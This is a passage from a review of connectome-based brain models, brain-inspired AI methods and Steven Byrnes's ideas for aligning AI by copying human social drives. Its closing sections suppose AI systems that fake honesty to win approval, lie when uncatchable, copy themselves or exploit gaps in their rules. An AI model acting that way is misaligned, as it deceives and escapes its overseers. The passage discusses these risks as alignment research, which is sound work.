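Two maps of the same fly, made with different software, differed about 80% as much as maps of that fly and the most similar other fly. Yad and Nabila could test this in only one fly, and one of the programs was an older one. But most of the flies came from different laboratories with different methods, so the differences between flies also include measurement errors, and the true biological differences may be smaller than they look.

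Yad and Nabila then trained a network with each fly's wiring to remember a heading, with errors of 0.3–1.6°. When they applied the trained settings to another fly's wiring, the typical error was 82–92°, about the same as guessing. The settings were so finely balanced that changing every connection by 1% raised the error to 10–28°.

Training with random noise made the networks less accurate but more robust. Yad and Nabila moved these networks to other maps and adjusted about 30 parameters, one for each cell type. This reduced the error to 8° when the maps differed only in filtering, but it remained at 61° after a change of software and 57° after a change of fly. Errors in the map therefore reduced the model's accuracy about as much as differences between flies did.

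Better maps will reduce the errors, but wiring will still vary between individuals. Real flies cope with this variation, and their compass drifts gradually in the dark instead of collapsing. Either the real circuit is much less sensitive to this variation than the trained networks are, or each fly keeps adjusting its settings to suit its wiring. Evidence from lobsters suggests that adjustment is at least part of the explanation.

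If each animal has its own working combination of strengths, averaging them across animals can produce a circuit that wouldn't work in any of them. Suppose the two steps in the chain have strengths of 1 and 6 in one animal, and 6 and 1 in another. Both circuits multiply the input by 6. Averaging the strengths gives 3.5 and 3.5, which multiply the input by 12.25. Researchers who want a universal human design can safely average what a mechanism does, but not always the settings that produce it.

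Models of individual people have hardly reached the stage where this matters. In a MedBound Times article, researchers in the field write that most so-called brain twins match their person barely better than they would if they used a random stranger's wiring. Such a twin may describe human brains in general but not that particular person's brain.

### What can researchers leave out?

No model includes every detail, and which details matter depends on the model's purpose. Lappalainen and colleagues left electrical synapses and neuromodulators out of their visual model, and it still predicted the responses of many cells to motion. In the model with a nerve cord, however, one missing electrical synapse was enough to block the escape signal.

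Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, looked for the neurons a simulation can do without. Other researchers had already reduced a simulated walking circuit to 148 neurons, most of them fixed inputs and outputs. Mahdavi and colleagues found that removing any one of its three connecting neurons stopped it from working. Changing only the task also changed the best solution. Besides the fixed inputs and outputs, the solutions for two tasks used 11 neurons between them, and only three of those appeared in both. Other small circuits also qualified when Mahdavi and colleagues accepted somewhat worse performance.

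The number of neurons needed depends on what counts as walking. The 148-neuron circuit keeps the rhythm but reportedly loses the ability to change its frequency with the stimulus, so it would be enough for studying where the rhythm comes from but not how a fly speeds up. All these results come from simulations, so they don't show that a real fly could walk without the other neurons.

Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, reach a similar view from models of neuron populations. They argue that a model's adequacy depends on what it has to explain, not on how much detail it contains. A model that replaces thousands of cells with their average activity may be enough to reproduce the slow waves of sleep. To predict how an anaesthetic produces such waves, the model must also include a quantity that corresponds to the receptors the drug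 affects. Even then, they warn, matching overall brain activity would not identify a unique molecular cause.

By the same standard, the sibling map can predict who will help whom without including neurons, but it would need them to predict how a drug or an injury would change the willingness to help. Nobody knows in advance how many neurons that would take or how detailed they would have to be. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to find out in small animals first. Researchers would collect activity, wiring and chemistry from the same worm, fly or young zebrafish, build the most detailed model they can, and then determine which details the model needs to behave like the animal.

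## Using brain mechanisms to make AI more capable

Someone who wants to make an AI system more capable can take one idea from the brain and ignore the rest, whereas someone emulating a fly has to keep every detail that makes it behave like a fly. Some evolutionary psychologists have argued that one idea won't be enough, because a mind consists of many specialised programs and an artificial mind will need them too.

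### Tooby's iron law of intelligence

Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, proposed that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He concluded that there is no master algorithm for intelligence, and that intelligence won't appear just because computers have enough transistors. On his account, evolution made people intelligent by adding programs that are each good at something different, such as judging distances or reading faces. This is an engineering version of the claim that the mind consists of modules.

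In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby describe one such program in mice. Males often kill pups that aren't their own. When a male mates, a timer in his nervous system starts counting the days of a typical pregnancy, and he stops killing pups a few days before his own could be born. The timer works very well, but only for this problem. They call this dedicated intelligence. They find improvisational intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, much harder to explain, and suggest that it may come from combining many dedicated programs.

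A system that combines programs has to determine when each one helps and when it does harm. It also needs a common format for programs that store information differently, and a way to override one program when two conflict. Tooby learned about such conflicts halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling interfered with getting to safety.

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) supports part of his argument with the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that every learning method does badly on some kind of data. For example, a program that fits a straight line to the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10 next. But a curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through the same four points and then reach 42, so the program would do badly on data that follow such curves. However, the theorem doesn't rule out a single method that does well on every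 problem people care about, because those problems may have a lot in common.

### What general models have done since

Large language models have gone a long way towards being such a method. By 2026, the same model could write working software, solve difficult mathematical problems, translate between languages and suggest what to cook. Developers give these models extra training in some skills but don't write a separate program for each. Much of the progress came from larger networks, more data and more computing power, the route Tooby expected to fail.

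He could still be right that intelligence requires specialists, if training produces them. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) found specialisation in a small image-recognition network. They trained its nine layers on photographs of things such as aeroplanes and cats, then reused some of the layers, in compressed form, in a network learning to read house numbers. The first two layers helped the new network learn, but the last two made it learn more slowly than starting from random weights.

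The early layers had therefore learned something about images in general, while the last layers had become so specialised in the first task that they interfered with the second. This is a small-scale example of the iron law, but training produced the specialists without anyone having to design them. Training also gave the layers the common format, because it adjusted them all together. The circuits that Anthropic's researchers traced in a language model also came from training, although the model used some of them for three languages, so not everything inside it is specialised. This defence supports the idea that intelligence contains specialists, but not that engineers have to identify and assemble them.

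Tooby's supporters have a better defence, which is that the models learned from text written mostly by people. To predict what an angry customer will write next, a model has to learn something about anger, so evolved programs may have shaped the models through the data. A general method that became as capable without any human data would be stronger evidence against the iron law. Programs that learn chess or Go by playing against themselves come close, but only within the game.

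### From the visual cortex to convolutional networks

Engineers have borrowed from brain research. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described neurons in the cat's visual cortex that each respond to light in one small part of the view. Kunihiko Fukushima used their findings to design an artificial network in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a practical version to recognise handwritten digits. These convolutional networks later dominated computer vision.

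A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. A filter that detects a vertical edge in one corner can therefore detect one anywhere. Reusing the filter also saves many weights. A layer with one unit for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image needs only 25 weights if it uses a single 5 × 5 filter, but 784 × 784, or 614,656, if every unit has its own connection to every pixel.

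But neurons in the visual cortex are not copies of one another. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, went back to the original recordings and found that they already contradicted the assumption that the neurons are identical. The cells responded to areas of the visual field that had different shapes and ranged from 4° to 10° across. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel reported that these areas also get larger away from the centre of gaze. The networks left out other properties too, such as many cells' preference for one eye.

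Fukushima took a general pattern from the brain (many small detectors, each responding to one place in the image) and simplified it to suit a computer by having detectors share a filter. The brain does not share filters this way, so a more accurate map of the cortex would not have suggested the idea. Sharing made the design practical because it left far fewer weights to learn. Shimon Ullman, a computer scientist who studies vision, calls deep networks a "highly reductionist" approach to modelling the cortex.

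### From animal conditioning to temporal-difference learning

The other famous case is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In a conditioning experiment, an animal learns that a signal such as a tone predicts food. The learning rule in the small-network studies described earlier compares the value of a choice with the reward that follows immediately. That isn't enough if a light comes between the tone and the food, because no food directly follows the tone.

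Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked on this problem in the 1980s. The solution, temporal-difference learning, also counts the value of whatever comes next:

new value = old value + α × (reward + value of the next signal − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate, as before. (The usual version also reduces the next value slightly, so that earlier rewards count for more.) Suppose α is 0.5, the food is worth 1 and both signals start at 0.

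| Trial | Error when food arrives | Value of the light afterwards | Value of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 20 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

On the first trial, only the light gains value. On the second, the light is already worth 0.5 when it appears, so the tone gains half of that. After many trials, the food no longer surprises the animal. If the animal can't tell when the tone will come, the prediction error now occurs at the tone instead.

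In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that some neurons that release dopamine behave in much the same way. They fire when a monkey unexpectedly gets juice. Once the monkey has learned that a signal predicts the juice, they fire at the signal instead. This is one of the best matches between an algorithm and the brain, but the algorithm was developed before the match was found.

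Gershman argues that even the behavioural experiments only weakly inspired temporal-difference learning. Sutton and Barto published a model of conditioning in 1981 and another in 1990, based on largely the same data. Only the later model used temporal-difference learning, which they had worked out in the meantime by clarifying the engineering problem. Gershman reasons that if the data had been a strong inspiration, they would have found the algorithm in 1981. This is a little too strict, because data can reveal a problem without supplying the answer. Animals showed that learning from a delayed reward was possible, but the engineers still had to work out how to do it.

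Gershman thinks ideas have mostly travelled into neuroscience from other fields. Information theory came from engineering, for example, and the models in which evidence builds up to a decision came from statistics. He recommends looking for convergence between engineering and neuroscience instead of inspiration from the brain. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find signs of it in the brain, the algorithm is probably on the right track, at least if the goal is human-like intelligence. But this kind of evidence tends to arrive late, as with temporal-difference learning, which engineers already knew worked by 1997.

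### The bitter lesson

Sutton later became the best-known critic of building human knowledge into AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of research and concluded that the most effective methods are general ones that use growing computing power. He argued that researchers keep building in what they know about a subject, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and a method based on search or learning overtakes theirs.

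His first example is chess. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which dismayed many researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Much the same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers gave up hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes, and kept only convolution and a few similar assumptions.

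Sutton and Tooby agree that the contents of a mind are enormously complicated. Tooby wants researchers to work out what evolution put there, while Sutton thinks the complexity is endless, so engineers should build only the methods that can discover it. The success of language models supports Sutton's view, although those models learned from what people had already discovered.

Sutton's examples mostly concern researchers' beliefs about their own thinking or the subject they were working on. Measuring a mechanism in a brain gives better evidence than introspection, so a method based on that mechanism might do better. But it would still have to be useful when a competing method has a hundred times more computing power. Convolution remained useful in this way for a long time because it was simple, worked at any scale and left the content of the filters to be learned.

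### The case for borrowing more

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola et al., 2022) called for a large research effort to find principles of biological intelligence and use them in AI. It proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a simulated or robotic animal passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from a real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017) had similarly argued for treating any computation found to be critical in the brain as a candidate for AI.

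The argument for starting with animals is that abstract thought may be a fairly small addition to their abilities, since perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought over perhaps less than 100,000. Zador had already written that human intelligence might be only a small step beyond a mouse's, and that only a machine with a brain-like structure could match the particular set of things people can do. He compared AI with an aeroplane, which flies faster than a bird but can't dive into the sea to catch a fish.

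AI developed in the opposite order. Language models learned to discuss philosophy and write software without first learning to run, climb or find food, and their structure has little in common with a mouse's brain. Zador and colleagues wrote that language models still struggled with cause and effect and with physical common sense, but their example was GPT-3, and later models do far better on such questions. Their argument remains more plausible for robots. Text contains little of what a squirrel needs to know about branches, and the experience of moving a body is harder to collect from the internet than sentences are.

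### The genomic bottleneck

Animals also start life with abilities that most artificial networks have to learn. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Zador mentions a system that learned to answer questions about images from more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to receive one about every three seconds, day and night, to get that many in a year. He argues that animals need fewer examples because evolution has already done much of the learning and stored the result in the genome.

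The genome is far too small to list a brain's connections. Human DNA has 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter carries 2 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) and the whole genome carries 6 billion. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 100 trillion synapses. Specifying which of the 100 billion neurons a synapse connects to takes 37 bits, because 37 yes-or-no questions can distinguish about 137 billion possibilities. The full list would therefore take 3,700 trillion bits.

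| | Genome, bits | Connections, bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, one bit per possible connection | 2 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁴ | About 2,000 times more than enough |
| Human, 37 bits per synapse | 6 × 10⁹ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | About 600,000 times too small |
| Human, one bit per synapse | 6 × 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ | About 17,000 times too small |

Zador rounds the shortfall up to at least a millionfold. The last row uses the more cautious estimate in *Lost in translation*. By either estimate, the human genome can only contain rules for building the brain, not a list of its connections. A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck. He suspects that it helps, because wiring rules short enough to fit in the genome have to be general enough to use in many places.

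*Lost in translation* instead treats the same arithmetic as a reason to think that much of the brain's working structure can't be the same in everyone. Because a small genome limits how much can be innate, the bottleneck alone doesn't show that most behaviour is innate. The bottleneck is still compatible with evolved programs such as the kinship estimator, since a few rules could produce the same mechanism in everyone while leaving most individual synapses to chance and experience.

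### Compressing a network

Shuvaev, Zador and their colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. They gave every unit in a large network a binary label, such as 0110100101. A much smaller network, representing the genome, took the labels of two units and calculated the weight of the connection between them. It could build the whole large network by repeating this for every pair.

To train the small network, they first trained the large one briefly on a task. They then adjusted the small network to produce similar weights, used it to rebuild the large network, and repeated the process, 500 times in the handwriting task. The table compares the rebuilt network, before any further training, with an ordinary network after training. Guessing would score 10%.

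| Task | Compression | Rebuilt network, before training | Ordinary network, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the first row, 1,973 numbers replaced 636,010. When the researchers shuffled the rebuilt weights, the score fell to chance, so the small network had stored more than their general range. In the video game *BeamRider*, a rebuilt network played almost as well as a trained one at about 3,500-fold compression. A human genome would require still more compression, but the method should compress larger networks more, because the labels grow much more slowly than the number of connections.

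Compression also improved some solutions. In a simulation that rewards a cheetah for moving forward, ordinary networks often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs, while the compressed networks ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the compressed version adapted faster than a fully trained network transferred without compression.

The benefits had limits. In the photograph task, the rebuilt network started with a higher score but learned no faster from there than an ordinary network with the same score. A network compressed for handwritten digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. Shuvaev and colleagues did not try to compete with the best systems of the time. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the method to recurrent networks. On two tasks, these networks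 performed as well as directly trained ones, and their weights were far more compressible.

Engineers need a bottleneck less than evolution does, because they can copy every weight of a trained model exactly, while an animal can't pass its synapses on to its offspring. The bottleneck is therefore worth adding only if it makes a network more robust or better at new tasks, as it did for the cheetah. According to *Complex computation from developmental priors*, researchers have not reproduced evolution's ability to keep discovering powerful new architectures.

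### Giving artificial networks a fly's wiring

If the fly's wiring contains useful solutions, engineers could copy it without knowing the rules that built it. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the female fly's connectome to control a simulated fly's body. They kept the wiring fixed and trained the neurons' properties, along with the parts that brought in sensory information and turned the output into movements. The controller first learned to imitate an ordinary artificial network that could already control walking, and then improved by trial and error.

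They compared it with a rewired version that kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections, and with an ordinary layered network that had more adjustable parameters. The table gives the average error in the body's direction, in degrees.

| Controller | Walking straight, 2 cm/s | Sharpest turn compared |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 11.00 |
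| Rewired, all connections equal | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.76 | 13.90 |

On the turn, the connectome controller scored 8.29 against 13.55 for the rewired version, but the rewired version also lacked synapse counts and signs. With all connections equal in both, the scores are 11.00 and 13.55, so only about half of the advantage clearly comes from which neurons connect. On the straight walk, all of the advantage comes from which neurons connect. However, the connectome controller needs more memory and more time per step than an ordinary network.

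A controller that moves a fly's body well doesn't necessarily work like a fly's brain. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, whereas it is inhibitory in Shiu's model of the fly brain. Both models performed well on their own tests, even though at least one must have the wrong sign for many neurons.

The fly's wiring evolved to control walking, but Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, tested the male fly's wiring on tasks that no fly has faced. They kept the pattern of 25.6 million connections and adjusted the strength of each one through training. One network learned to add whole numbers with totals up to 100. On sums it had not seen, it scored 92.77% on average, compared with 67.93% for rewired networks, although the worst of its four runs scored 78.79%.

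Another network received simulated sensations in a fly's legs, such as strong pressure on one leg followed by a weak movement of another, and had to match them with sentences built from a 100-word vocabulary. It scored a point only if it matched both the original events and the same events in reverse order with the right descriptions. Guessing would succeed one time in six. The real wiring scored 61.59% and the rewired networks 44.17%, averaged over four ways of connecting the inputs and outputs. In one of those arrangements, the real wiring beat all 20 rewired networks.

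Cho and colleagues don't know which feature of the wiring helped. In the real connectome, about 30% of connections have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5% after rewiring. Random wiring with as many two-way connections might work just as well, in which case engineers could use that feature without a connectome. The results also aren't competitive, since a pocket calculator adds without error and 25.6 million adjustable weights are a lot for sums up to 100.

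Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found almost no advantage in the fly's visual wiring. When networks with the real wiring and random wiring both started from scratch, their errors differed by only 0.002, in favour of the random wiring. In an initial comparison, the network with the real wiring had seemed to learn faster, with an error of 0.514 against 0.698 after five training steps. But both networks had started with settings from a model trained on the real wiring, a bias like those in the null-wiring comparisons described earlier.

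That exposes a flaw in the first comparison, but it isn't strong evidence that the wiring is useless. Dhiman stopped after at most ten training steps, when the networks had barely begun to learn. In the stricter comparison, which preserved each neuron's number of connections, Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in a network of 1.5 million connections. Each swap changes two connections, so at least two-thirds of the original wiring remained. Cho and colleagues shuffled their network until less than 1% of its original wiring remained.

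Earlier results that Cho and colleagues review are also mixed. In one study, random networks performed about as well as biological ones. In another, small pieces of the fly connectome performed no better than random networks but were more robust to losing neurons. The locomotion result is the most promising for engineers because the task suits the wiring, and the network with that wiring outperformed both an ordinary network and a rewired one. Nobody has yet shown that the advantage carries over to a physical robot or a body unlike a fly's.

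### Which kind of map has helped engineers

Among the levels Marr described, the most useful to engineers have been the problem the brain solves and rough versions of the procedure it uses. Conditioning experiments helped to pose the problem of learning from delayed rewards, and Sutton and Barto found a procedure for it. Engineers took a general arrangement of detectors from the visual cortex and simplified it until it no longer described the cortex accurately. Work based on the brain's exact wiring has so far produced research results but no widely used system. None of these ideas came from a map of an evolved program like the kinship estimator, though such maps may be more relevant to giving a machine human-like motives.

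Energy use may give engineers a reason to study the brain's physical machinery more closely. Zador and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain uses about 20 watts. The same energy would run a brain for about 5,700 years. This comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because millions of people can use one trained model and the brain's figure excludes the energy used during evolution, but the gap is still very large. Neurons save energy by firing rarely, often less than once a second in the cortex. Some experimental chips that use spikes need much less power than ordinary ones, although Gershman notes that researchers don't yet know which biological details matter for their performance.

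Most AI developers have had little reason to find out, since ordinary chips are more convenient. When Harvard set up an institute for research on natural and artificial intelligence, Gershman told its directors to limit its computing budget to the power of a light bulb if they really wanted AI inspired by biology, but they did not take his advice.

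## Copying human motives to make AI safer

Some AI safety researchers study the brain to find out how a machine could come to care about people. They work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even in situations they never tested. Human brains already do something similar. Nobody is born knowing what a job or a bank is, yet an adult can feel sorry for a neighbour who has lost her job, guilty about having caused it, or angry that her bank treated her unfairly. The brain has somehow attached these feelings to concepts it had to learn. If researchers knew how, they might be able to build the same mechanism into a machine.

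Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, has spent years developing a detailed version of this idea. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) argues that if people can act in ways that lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too. If people can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds. How human-like the systems must be matters a lot, since ordinary decency may require a body, a childhood and neighbours of roughly equal strength. Human care also often fails. *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI?* treats parents' devotion as evolution's solution to one special case of alignment, but points out that many parents neglect or abuse their children.

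In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes argues that human intelligence comes from a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than language models. He expects someone to reverse-engineer or reinvent it eventually, which would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. He is mainly concerned with this kind of AGI rather than with chatbots, and some of his proposals may not apply if language models reach AGI first.

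### A learning system and a steering system

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts in *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like AGI. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, the amygdala and the cerebellum. It starts with random settings or an empty memory and acquires all its knowledge from experience. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The genome specifies its rules, including basic rewards such as food being good when you are hungry and pain being bad.

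When a child eats a strawberry for the first time, a circuit in the brainstem detects sugar, and the steering system issues a reward. The learning system links that reward to the berry's colour, its name and the shop that sells it, so the word "strawberry" soon becomes appealing too, even though the steering system never learns what a strawberry is.

In reinforcement learning, programmers write the reward function, the rule that assigns rewards. Byrnes thinks that the builders of a brain-like AGI would also have to write one, and that this would be their best opportunity to influence its motives. He therefore wants to know what reward function evolution gave people.

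Good evidence supports parts of this picture. Dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much as a reward-learning algorithm predicts. In flies, dopamine changes synapses in the mushroom body. The main neurons there vary widely from one fly to another, as one might expect in a region that relies on learning. The genomic bottleneck is also consistent with this picture, because even a small genome could specify a short list of rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes for bringing much of the neuroscience literature together in this scheme.

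But none of this shows that 90% of the brain starts out knowing nothing. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* itself calls the split a hypothesis. The bottleneck is also compatible with the opposite view, since Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed networks could recognise most handwritten digits before further training. A small genome might give the cortex a similar head start. Asterisk describes an intermediate possibility, in which evolution gave different parts of the cortex different training goals, so that each learns what the animal will need.

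Evolutionary psychologists think much more is innate than Byrnes does, and he rejects their view that the genome supplies ready-made concepts. Their experiments can't settle this disagreement, because most test adults, whose behaviour reflects both innate rewards and decades of learning. For example, the sibling data would look the same whether a kinship estimator were a small innate circuit that adjusts the rewards for helping a sibling or a specialised program in the cortex. Evidence from brains with very little experience would be more informative.

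### How innate circuitry could recognise a hurt friend

If the split is right, the learning system stores the thought "my friend is hurt" as an unlabeled pattern of activity that probably differs from person to person, so the genome cannot specify the pattern in advance. Yet the pattern has to trigger an innate reaction, or we would feel nothing at the thought. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, and *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives early examples of how the brain might solve it.

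He set out a fuller answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* in 2024, and a preprint from May 2026 with the same title presents the current version. The proposal has four ingredients:

1. **Crude innate detectors.** The brainstem reacts to simple patterns, such as the scuttling of a spider. Some detectors respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking, and these switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person".
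2. **Predictors that learn.** Small groups of neurons learn which thoughts tend to come with an innate reaction, and can then trigger the reaction themselves. This is why you may shudder when someone tells you that there is a spider behind you, although you can't see it.
3. **Control of attention.** If a spider appears while you are daydreaming about a singer, a simple predictor would learn to fear the singer. The brainstem prevents this by forcing your attention onto the spider, and the predictor learns only while you are attending to what you see.
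4. **A brief reading of someone else's feelings.** The "person" signal makes the brain stop attending to its own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. The areas that represent feelings then settle on whatever fits the rest of the current thought, which is about the other person.

Suppose your friend Maya shuts her hand in a car door. You hear her cry out, and the "person" signal comes on. Her injury briefly activates your brain's representation of pain, and a predictor trained on your own injuries sends a pain signal to the steering system. Because the "person" signal is on at the same time, the steering system can classify the pain as someone else's without any information about Maya, hands or car doors.

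What it does next depends on two more quantities. One records whether you regard the person as a friend or an enemy. The other is a burst of arousal that reflects how much is at stake, so that your boss's mood affects you more than your neighbour's. Byrnes describes the circuit in words and diagrams, but a simple version would be

reward = friend or enemy × importance × how good the other person seems to feel.

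The numbers in this table are made up.

| Event | Friend (+1) or enemy (−1) | Importance | Apparent feeling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close friend hurts her hand | +1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| A neighbour gets good news | +1 | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| An enemy hurts his hand | −1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

The first two quantities together act rather like a welfare trade-off ratio, but they produce a feeling about the other person's state instead of a decision about what to give up for them.

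The same circuit could also make people want to be liked. It responds strongly when someone looks you in the eye. That person is usually thinking about you, so if they seem pleased, it is mostly with you. Byrnes uses this to explain why some people care more about being admired than about others' happiness. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly notices people across the room would be rewarded mostly for being liked, and would learn to seek that.

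### How far to trust the sketch

Byrnes is less confident about the more specific parts of his proposal. He is very sure of the first two ingredients and feels good about the other two, but he calls his examples of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He guesses that the "person" signal is in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus. He suggests looking for it by locating the neurons that detect faces, seeing which neurons they connect to, and studying those one at a time. A wiring map would make this search much easier.

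Experiments on rats offer a little support for Byrnes's circuit. Rats in a T-shaped maze choose the arm that helps another rat, and rats release a trapped companion, but only if they are friendly towards the other rat. Byrnes admits that these results don't require his circuit. If happy rats squeak in a particular way, a simple innate liking for that squeak could produce the same behaviour.

The model makes a testable prediction. The steering system can interpret pain, warmth or arousal but not a concept such as "saxophone", so a social instinct should respond directly only to what another person seems to feel, never to what they see or think. Byrnes finds that this matches everyday experience, but that is weak evidence because he built the model to explain everyday experience.

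*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers a simpler explanation. People constantly imagine how others will react, and doing what others want often feels good, even when they are strangers. Simulating people may therefore create some desire to satisfy them. If so, an AI that became better at predicting people would already be much of the way to being aligned with them. But con artists predict people well and use that skill to cheat them. Byrnes can explain this more easily, because in his model a person can read others' feelings accurately but get little reward from them. In a reply to a reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he attributes sociopathy mainly to weak social rewards.

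### Which motives to leave out

Human social instincts have also produced torture, feuds and wars, so a faithful copy of them would be dangerous. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the circuit's effects into four rewards, and he now proposes to copy only those in the top row of his table.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking of you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like you |
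| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

The change could be as simple as fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at a positive value, so that the enemy's injured hand in the earlier example would give a reward of −0.4 instead of +0.4. *Notes on technical alignment* argues that an AI without spite could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. A more serious problem is that the AI may need to have an emotion itself to recognise it in others. If so, its designers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

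Deleting the bottom row wouldn't remove all competition either, because the same Approval Reward that makes people follow norms and take pride in being honest also makes them chase status.

Byrnes wants to keep Approval Reward anyway, because Sympathy Reward would be dangerous without it. A powerful system that wanted only to increase human pleasure might strap everyone to a table and drug them. Approval Reward should counter this by making the system respect what people want and care what kind of agent it is. The two have to be balanced. Byrnes reasons that very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should work. He concedes that the argument isn't airtight, and he doesn't know the right strength.

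Designers would also have to influence what the system takes pride in. In Byrnes's example, a man might become a proud wine expert because he admires people who love wine, or because he loves wine himself and comes to admire others who do. Byrnes distrusts the first route for AI. If the system wants a particular person's approval, it will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest earns the approval. He prefers to start from an innate dislike of confusion, which he thinks can grow into pride in finding the truth and telling people about it.

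The result would be what Byrnes calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would study the risks from advanced AI and tell people their options, even unwelcome ones. He acknowledges that its temperament would resemble his own. He also writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but thinks the other plans are worse.

### The same motive in a different mind

Even a well-chosen human motive may have different effects in a machine, because people have bodies, grow up in a culture, think at human speed and can rarely do whatever they like. Byrnes discusses several ways this could go wrong.

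The system might care about the wrong things. People's innate detectors reliably respond to family members and ignore bacteria, but people disagree about flies. An AI could end up as indifferent to humans as we are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can use existing software that recognises faces and speech, and can test what it responds to. But these detectors only start the learning process. Humans can talk themselves out of sympathy when it is unpleasant or inconvenient, and a machine that learns similarly might do the same.

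A superhuman system's power may be a bigger problem. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, whereas such a system might know that nobody could ever catch it. But people are also honest out of pride, and some try to live up to the standards of a cartoon character, even though the character will never know what they do. Byrnes concludes that kindness can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the designers set it up correctly.

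History gives little reassurance that power won't corrupt human motives. Byrnes mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed sane and humble through 30 years of considerable power in Singapore. But one favourable case is little evidence of how often power corrupts, and Lee was still mortal and had to live among other people.

Designers must also decide whether to keep training the system's emotional reactions as it learns. If they continue training on examples labelled "honest" or "dishonest", new technology will eventually create cases in which the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If they stop, the reactions will stay attached to old concepts while the system's understanding changes. Byrnes leans towards continuing, and points out that human societies face much the same choice with their own values.

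*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble ours, as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever the AI has a chance to do something dangerous. For example, it would be useful for an AI to firmly refuse to copy itself onto other computers, although no human has an instinct like this. If the argument is right, engineers could make a system safe without knowing how human kindness works. But the essay concedes that an AI with long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its rules happen to allow. A general concern for people might stop such a plan even if no specific refusal covered it.

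### Training AI on brain data

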